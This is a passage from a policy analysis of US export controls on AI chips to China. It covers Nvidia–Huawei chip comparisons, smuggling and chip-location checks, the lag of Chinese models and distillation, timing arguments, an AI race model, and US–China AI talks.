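| Comparison | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and H20 | 6.7 | Arithmetic |
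| H200 and Ascend 910C | 1.3 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| B300 (the best Blackwell chip) and Ascend 950 | 6.75 | 4-bit arithmetic |
| B300 and Ascend 950DT | 2 | Memory bandwidth |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's whole output in 2026 | about 25 | Arithmetic, all chips together |

Feith's figures fit a comparison of Nvidia's B300 with the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip. The B300 has about five times the computing power at 8-bit precision and almost seven times at 4-bit. Epoch AI also expects a 17.5-fold gap in 2027, when Nvidia plans to release Rubin Ultra, though recent reports suggest that the largest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028.

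The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT, a version of the 950 with fast memory, moves 4 terabytes a second, and the B300 moves 8. Epoch AI guesses that the Huawei chip costs about half as much as the B300, so a company that uses its chips mainly to answer users' questions might get the same bandwidth per dollar from either one.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on whole systems than on single chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips with very fast links, while Nvidia's standard Blackwell system joins 72 chips. If the 384 are 910Cs, the Huawei system has the computing power of about 295 H100s and the Nvidia system that of about 180. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips, and the company has none to spare.

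Blackwell's advantage over Nvidia's older H200 chip also depends on the task. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* cites an IFP estimate that Blackwell trains models about 1.5 times as fast as the H200. Nvidia's own data show that the 72-chip system improves some models' performance tenfold over H200 servers.

All these ratios come from data sheets, and Huawei's software makes the real gap wider. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

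Total output matters more for judging the controls than any comparison of single chips, and the estimates of it agree. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire reached 4 percent by assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and Feith cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production.

### Whether the controls build up China's chip industry

The usual objection is that this gap is temporary, because the controls push China to make its own chips. Huawei's growth appears to support this objection. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when Chinese companies legally received about a million from Nvidia. Huawei made 800,000 in 2025, and has since passed Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing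 the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the United States restricted the H20. ITIF, a think tank that favours some sales, concludes in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the ban "had been achieving exactly what China wanted".

In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) explains how this might work as a loop. Controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese AI companies come to depend on domestic ones, which local governments subsidise. That dependence gives the companies a reason to follow the state's priorities. To earn further support they must show good results, so they seek capabilities from any available source, including by distilling American models. Distillation then leads Washington to tighten the controls.

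The subsidies favour Chinese chips only slightly. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing bill if it uses domestic chips and 30 percent if it doesn't. A bill of 10 million yuan for domestic chips would fall to 6 million after the refund. If the company could do the same work on Nvidia chips for 8.5 million, it would pay 5.95 million, so a 15 percent lower price is enough to cancel the subsidy's effect. Sun's loop works mainly because Nvidia chips are scarce, and Beijing's import limits now help to keep them scarce.

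Sun says the loop holds only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models. If the gap becomes too wide, depending on those chips leads to failure. Sun thinks the gap is not yet that wide, and doesn't want the United States to abandon the controls.

Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without being provoked by comparable American controls. This is good evidence that Beijing would have backed a domestic chip industry anyway, but weak evidence of how fast that industry would have grown. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia, so Huawei had few customers to learn from, whatever the government wanted. Sun quotes another congressional witness, Kyle Chan, who said the controls had set off an "accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to build a domestic supply chain.

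The controls on AI chips give Huawei customers by keeping Nvidia out of China, but the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory stop Huawei from making enough good chips to serve them. Both sides of the dispute tend to treat the controls as one policy despite these opposite effects.

Memory is currently the tighter limit. Before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Around 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. Huawei's 910C also often contained processor dies from TSMC, so the company's recent growth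 is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's main memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei relied on this memory and a little from a smaller Chinese firm, it would make only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. This projection is probably too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which are half of Huawei's 2026 production. Even if Huawei also used smuggled memory equal to ten times the domestic supply, an implausibly large amount, Epoch AI calculates that it would make 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

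The supply of processor dies constrains China less. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Limits on chipmaking equipment have evidently not stopped SMIC from expanding.

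The controls have limited the quality of the chips China makes. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does on the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC also seems to lose more dies to defects. This is probably why Huawei shrank each of the two dies in its chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones, by the usual formula in which the share of good dies falls exponentially with their area. Because of the change, the 950 does less 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C.

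Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year in 2025. Without any controls, if Chinese companies had spent all of that on B300s at about $40,000 each, they would have got 1.25 million chips, equivalent in computing power to around 3.2 million H100s. That is more than China's total stock from all sources at the end of 2025. The true figure would be lower, because the companies would have spent some of the money on other things, Nvidia could not have made so many extra chips at once, and Beijing might have limited purchases anyway. But even a third of the 3.2 million would exceed Huawei's output for 2026.

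Without any export controls, Huawei would have sold fewer chips in China, but it could have bought Korean memory freely, and SMIC could have bought the best Dutch machines. Lifting only the chip controls would hurt Huawei more than lifting all of them. The evidence supports Huang's claim that keeping Nvidia out helped Huawei, but at least until 2028, China would get much less computing power from Huawei than it lost from Nvidia.

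### Finding smuggled chips

The controls could keep more computing power from China than they do now. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips amount to three-quarters of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and BIS has done little in public to stop the smuggling. In June 2026, after the largest smuggling case so far, Feith knew of no resulting additions to the Entity List and no major BIS investigation in South-East Asia. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries gives BIS officials a chance to stop suspicious sales, but it also gives them many more applications to review.

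Prosecutors have been more active. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of smuggling $160 million of chips. In March 2026 it charged several people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China. The allegations had not been proved in court when Epoch AI wrote about them in April. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, which suggests it can spot a suspicious buyer even if the case then takes a long time.

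The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to establish what happened to a shipment. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The remaining 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

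Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and investigators had not established any diversion by the start of December 2026. A gap between imports and installed equipment can have innocent causes, such as servers still in boxes or in transit. Epoch AI allows that none of the chips may have gone to China. If all of them did, they would make up more than a third of the smuggling it found in public allegations.

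### Checking a chip's location

Location verification might settle such a case much faster. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 200 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm this way that a chip is in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

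A slow reply proves much less, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay. A smuggler could disconnect the chips from the internet so they don't reply, or try to extract the secret key and use it to answer from another machine. Inspectors can therefore use the method to identify which chips are where they should be, which leaves fewer to look for.

It should also be fairly cheap. Nvidia's recent chips already contain a suitable key, so the main costs are writing secure software, running servers near the large data centres and paying people to follow up on missing chips. Requiring new hardware would cost more and would not cover chips already sold.

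Nvidia objected strongly to government-imposed controls inside its chips. In August 2025 it said that its products had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them, because hackers could exploit any hidden way in. This is a serious objection to a switch that can disable a chip remotely. It applies less to software that only reports a chip's location, although that software also gives attackers another target. Nvidia has since developed tracking software of its own.

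Beijing objects as well. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20. Chinese companies could refuse to buy chips that an American company can track, which would affect licensed sales such as those of the H200. A refusal would do much less to hinder checks for smuggling, which would mostly involve data centres in places like Malaysia and Singapore, where Beijing has no say over the terms of sale.

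The location checks would not stop companies in China from using chips remotely. If a company in Beijing rented a chip in Johor over the internet, the checks would always show the chip in Johor, so BIS would still need to know who the data centre's customers are.

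## Whether less computing power leaves Chinese AI behind for long

The United States has roughly five to ten times as much AI computing power as China, but the best public US models are only months ahead. The value of the controls therefore depends on how large a lead in AI the extra computing power provides, and whether that lead will last until AI is powerful enough for it to matter.

### How far Chinese models trail

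Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap looked smaller in early 2026. Most of the best open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) are Chinese, and Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. But Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace it would take almost seven months to gain 8 points.

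The gap is hard to measure partly because models come out at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 160 in June, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. Matching it to the June model gives a gap of four months, and matching it to the January model gives nine. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives six and a half, which is probably the fairest estimate.

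How close Chinese AI models appear to American ones can depend heavily on the test. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published an assessment of the model's hacking ability. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

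Moonshot then quickly closed part of that lead. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since.

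Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. That figure is hard to interpret, because two models can both do well on an easy test and differ greatly on a hard one. The hacking results are a better guide to the gap in dangerous abilities.

All these comparisons use released models, and American developers have better ones in-house. 机器之心, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's best released model scores 179.4 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, while an internal model from November scores 186.3. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point gap is about two months' progress. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable figures for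 them.

### Why the gap is not larger

The difference in computing power alone would suggest a longer lag. McGuire puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, if nothing else mattered, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power would need about 13 months to reach the leader's present position, and a country with a tenth about 19.

Better algorithms shorten the lag, because they reduce the computing power needed to match a given model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Combining that with the growth in computing power cuts the expected lag to nine to 13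 months. This estimate is rough, because their largest experiments used about a ten-millionth as many operations as a leading model might.

These gains came from published work, so Chinese developers could use them as soon as anyone else. Chinese companies also publish methods that help one another. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that DeepSeek had found a form of "attention", the step in which a model relates each word to the others, that needs less computing power, and that its Chinese rival Z.AI adopted it.

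A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to look for such savings. DeepSeek had to train on H800s, which have slowed links between chips. Its programmers worked around this by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15 percent) to manage traffic between chips, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics. The brief adds that such work takes scarce engineers away from other tasks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

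Some algorithms also help more when a developer has more computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A Chinese company that reads about the design but has only enough computing power for medium-sized runs would get less from it than an American company that can do larger ones.

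### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The stronger model's owner may have spent heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever worked, but the developer copying it needs only the finished answers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns of this kind. Chan says the campaigns use networks of accounts that hide who is querying the models. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used both distillation and export-controlled Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3.

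Chan thinks that distillation should be stopped but that it does not fully explain China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories publish original work that American researchers respect. Recent delays suggest that distillation still matters a good deal. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model was late partly because of better American safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

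These safeguards don't require export controls, because American companies can block suspicious accounts themselves. They can also keep their best models in-house so that outsiders can't query them. If distillation is a large part of how Chinese developers keep up, stopping it might extend the American lead as much as another rule on chips would.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

Chinese developers also narrow the gap by renting chips abroad. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The company usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with it told Reuters that it expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until mid-2027.

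Longer gaps between releases would increase a company's average lag. Suppose a new Moonshot model is four months behind the American frontier at release. If its successor comes out six months later, the lag grows to ten months in the meantime and averages seven. If the successor takes a year, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. This assumes each new model is only four months behind at release, which would be harder with fewer chips. Another Chinese company might also release a better model before Moonshot's next one, in which case the national lag would grow by less than Moonshot's.

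This is the most direct evidence that computing power affects how fast a Chinese company advances, because it concerns the same company and staff with fewer chips. But it is a forecast from unnamed people about a complete cut-off, which the November rule on remote access does not impose.

Chinese companies have fewer chips partly because they spend less, not only because of the controls. Chan says Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Whatever Liang says about DeepSeek, most Chinese start-ups could not match American spending even if Nvidia were free to sell them any chip.

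### Anthropic's account of its own progress

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on how the company's models had improved, in response to an OpenAI proposal for limits on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

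Opponents of the controls can cite the first half of this. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months. They would provide little more than 1 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Export controls cannot plausibly keep China from assembling that many chips, so a Chinese developer that knew Anthropic's methods could probably train a similar model.

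Supporters can cite the second half, because Anthropic had to discover those methods, and that took many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

A laboratory with equally good researchers but a fifth of its rival's computing power would progress about half as fast, and one with a tenth would progress about a third as fast. As AI systems do more of the research, the supply of research labour also comes to depend on chips. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers depended only on computing power, a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's computing power would progress only a fifth as fast.

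The exponents are guesses, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli says METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself, but he puts AI's share below half once he counts the extra computing power Anthropic would have had reason to add.

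Both sides are partly right, because inventing a method takes more computing power than copying it. The formula implies that Chinese laboratories would fall further behind each year if they had to invent everything themselves. But they have stayed about a year or less behind the frontier since 2023, apart from a peak of 14 months, which suggests that they learn a lot from others. Having fewer chips seems to make them follow more slowly but not to stop them. The American lead could grow if American companies became more secretive and blocked distillation, since Chinese developers would then have to repeat more of the experiments.

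### The timing argument

A lead of a few months matters most if AI becomes transformative while China is still short of chips. The ICLE brief, which is neutral on the controls, describes two scenarios. In one, transformative AI arrives within two or three years and the controls limit what China can do with it. In the other, it takes ten years or more, and China makes its own chips by then. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the restrictions would help China win in the long run unless AI did something important soon.

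Suppose China's chip supply will match America's in 2032. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will be short of chips for another four years. If it arrives in 2036, the shortage will have ended four years earlier, and the United States will have given up a decade of sales and gained a strong competitor.

The controls could even make things worse if they led China to catch up in chipmaking sooner. Without them, for example, China might still depend on Nvidia when transformative AI arrived in 2033, and not catch up until 2035. If the controls led it to catch up before 2033, it would have its own supply of chips by then.

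People can support the controls without being sure that transformative AI will arrive before China catches up. If the controls would do 10 units of good if it arrives before then and 3 units of harm if it arrives afterwards, they are worth having when the chance of the earlier arrival is above 23 percent. If the good and the harm were equal, that chance would have to be above 50 percent.

Chips also matter after training. According to Patel, the economic and military gains from a model come from running it at scale, which takes a great deal of computing power. Even if China copied an American model within six months, it might be able to run far fewer instances of it. Limiting China's capacity to run models is a better reason for the controls than preserving the American lead in models, because distillation and open publication do not provide chips. The argument is weaker for jobs limited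 by memory bandwidth, where the H20s that China bought legally do well.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on chipmaking equipment. This fits the timing argument well because it would slow China's own chipmaking. But it would also give China more computing power in the years before it catches up, so it suits people who expect transformative AI to arrive late.

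The ICLE brief adds a drawback of the controls that does not depend on AI. If China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories there.

### Testing the claim that progress had stalled

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies the timing argument to the H200. It starts from a January 2026 article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. They reasoned that the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain if superintelligence was achievable and hard to imitate, and China was racing towards it. The Brookings article argues that progress has levelled off, since scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and language models have become hard to tell apart. It concludes that strict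 controls would mostly cost American companies sales.

This had some basis. Developers measure pretraining by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Three Anthropic models in a row had a loss of 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, because reinforcement learning had improved them after pretraining. The loss then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for the internal model of November, so pretraining had not reached a limit either.

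Other measures count against a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI also reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR measures progress by how long the programming tasks a model can handle would take a person. Understanding AI reports that the model behind the first ChatGPT could handle tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, tasks of three hours.

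The plateau that Brookings described in February 2026 was therefore not real. Brookings' example of Chinese independence has also become less convincing. It said Z.AI had built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips, but Reuters' source said the new American limits on computing power could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Z.AI apparently still relies partly on American chips.

Rapid progress does not prove that superintelligence is close. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but its models' abilities have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree on why. Chinese developers have so far imitated each American advance within months, which also weakens Sullivan and Feldman's case.

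### Which date comes first

Forecasts of when AI will become transformative differ by a decade or more. Amodei suggested in early 2025 that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's scenarios of May 2026 are set in 2028. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted in early 2025 that the heads of AI companies had their own incentives, so he added a few years to their forecasts and arrived at 2030 or a little later. People who share Thompson's doubts about the controls often expect transformative AI to take ten years or more.

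China is unlikely to catch up before 2030, though the date is uncertain. Huawei's output is now under 4 percent of Nvidia's. That share would have to nearly double every year for five years for Huawei to match Nvidia by 2031, but Epoch AI projects that it will be lower in 2028. Chan says that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but that commercial use is probably years away.

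If Anthropic or Lambert is about right, transformative AI would arrive while China was still short of chips. If it takes until the late 2030s, China could well have caught up. China might also need much less computing power than the US has, since a fairly small share of what China has now would be enough to train a model like Claude in 2026.

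## Whether controls make a race or an agreement more likely

Even a lead that lasts until AI becomes transformative reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to be careful. Safety-minded people disagree most sharply about whether the controls encourage such care or provoke a race, and whether they make an agreement with Beijing more or less likely.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful a team can be when rivals are close behind in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the team's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of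 0.3 therefore has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The model also includes hostility, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and a short formula gives its level of safety (up to the maximum of 1):

Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

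Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then succeed only about one time in five, but it prefers those odds to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. The second team then cannot get ahead even with no precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team gains something from the leader's success and is less willing to gamble, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead.

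| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Supporters of the controls want a larger lead, and critics fear more enmity. By this formula, the controls make the leader more careful only if they increase the lead proportionally more than the enmity. Between the last two rows of the table, the lead grows by 50 percent but enmity grows by 80 percent, so the risk rises.

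Enmity is a fixed number in the model, so the model can't be used to tell which effect is larger in practice. The paper suggests lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies or merging projects, and chip controls work against at least technology sharing. The paper also mentions that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race allows, but it does not model such an agreement or the bargaining that would lead to it.

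Two of the model's assumptions make the controls look better than they should. The leader in the model uses its whole lead to take precautions, but American companies have so far given up only weeks of theirs. The lead that matters is also the one over the second team, and the controls don't widen it if that team is also American.

The model also shows a higher risk when teams know each other's capabilities, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to negotiate. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50 percent if nobody knows how capable any team is, and 67 percent if everybody knows how capable every team is. An agreement would need inspections, which reveal capabilities. If it then collapsed, the two sides would race knowing more about each other than before.

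In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sihao Huang of RAND described three ways to avoid a race. One side can get so far ahead that there is no contest, the two sides can coordinate, or the leader can convince its rival that losing would not be so bad, for instance by promising to share the benefits of AI. He supported the export controls as a way for the US to get that far ahead, and wanted talks with China at the same time.

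Promising to share benefits could reduce enmity without giving up any chips, and might offset some of the hostility the controls cause. But Beijing has little reason to believe that a country that refuses to sell it chips will later share something far more valuable.

### How likely an agreement would have to be

An invented example shows how much depends on the chance of an agreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent under an agreement, 40 percent in a race with a comfortable American lead and 70 percent in a close race. If the controls preserve the lead but leave only a 10 percent chance of an agreement, the total risk is:

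0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.37

Without the controls, any race would be close. If *q* is the chance of an agreement without the controls, the total risk is 0.7 − 0.6*q*, which is lower than 0.37 only when *q* is above 55 percent. Dropping the controls would therefore reduce the total risk only if it made an agreement more than five times as likely.

| Assumption changed | Risk with controls | Chance of agreement needed to justify dropping them |
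|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 55% |
| A race with a comfortable lead has a risk of 60%, not 40% | 55% | 25% |
| A race without controls has a risk of 50%, not 70% | 37% | 33% |
| The chance of agreement with controls is 30%, not 10% | 31% | 65% |

Changing a single number can reverse the answer. If dropping the controls would make an agreement 30 percent likely, the total risk would be 52 percent, which is higher than the 37 percent in the first row but lower than the 55 percent in the second.

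The second row describes a leader that wastes most of its lead, which is closer than the first row to what American companies have done so far. The third allows that the United States might keep some of its lead without controls, because its companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Both rows make it easier to justify dropping the controls, but doing so would still have to make an agreement at least two and a half times as likely.

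Washington could also keep the controls and promise to lift them once China signs an agreement, roughly as Mallaby proposes. If that promise raised the chance of an agreement from 10 to 30 percent, the total risk would be 31 percent, as in the last row. Dropping the controls first would be better only if it made an agreement more than 65 percent likely.

The agreement would also have to last. If half of such agreements collapsed into a close race after China had received its chips, the average risk under an agreement would be 40 percent. That is no lower than the risk in a race with a comfortable lead, so the United States would gain nothing by signing.

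### What the two governments have discussed

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China reportedly made lifting the chip controls a condition for discussing safety. Six months later, with the controls still in force, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under Trump, export controls became part of trade negotiations. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing who sits on advisory bodies of China's Commerce Ministry, describes how this happened. In May 2025 Washington held up sales to China of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft technology, reportedly because China was slow to resume exports of rare earths. At talks in London in June, the Americans agreed to remove a series of restrictions, and the Chinese agreed to approve qualifying export licences. Cui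 thinks this was probably the first time Washington had responded to Beijing's concerns about export controls, which it had always called a non-negotiable security matter.

The London talks show that the United States will trade some controls for something it wants badly enough. In 2025 it wanted minerals.

AI itself returned to the agenda in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. He said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September the two sides had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

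At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

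Before the third meeting, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remark suggests that Beijing may have asked for better chips, but not that it offered anything on AI safety in return. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology.

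Trump was more reluctant than Xi to restrict AI. In Washington, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he opposed more guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules on AI, and Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

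This weakens the case for dropping the controls to get an agreement. Dropping them might make China more willing to sign, but China was already asking for coordination, and Trump did not want limits. It also weakens the case for using a lead as leverage. If Bessent and Trump are both right about their reasons, the American lead made China more willing to discuss limits but made the United States less willing to accept them.

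Xi gives up little by making these appeals, however, because China is behind and would gain from rules that held back the leading country. The appeals are therefore weak evidence that he would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### How Beijing has answered the rules

China has answered new American restrictions with protests and sometimes with restrictions of its own.

| American measure | Chinese response |
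|---|---|
| December 2024: limits on memory and chipmaking equipment | The next day, a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 13 May 2025: guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips | Protests on 15 and 19 May |
| 12 September 2025: 23 Chinese companies added to the Entity List | The next day, investigations into imports of American analog chips and into US discrimination against Chinese chips |
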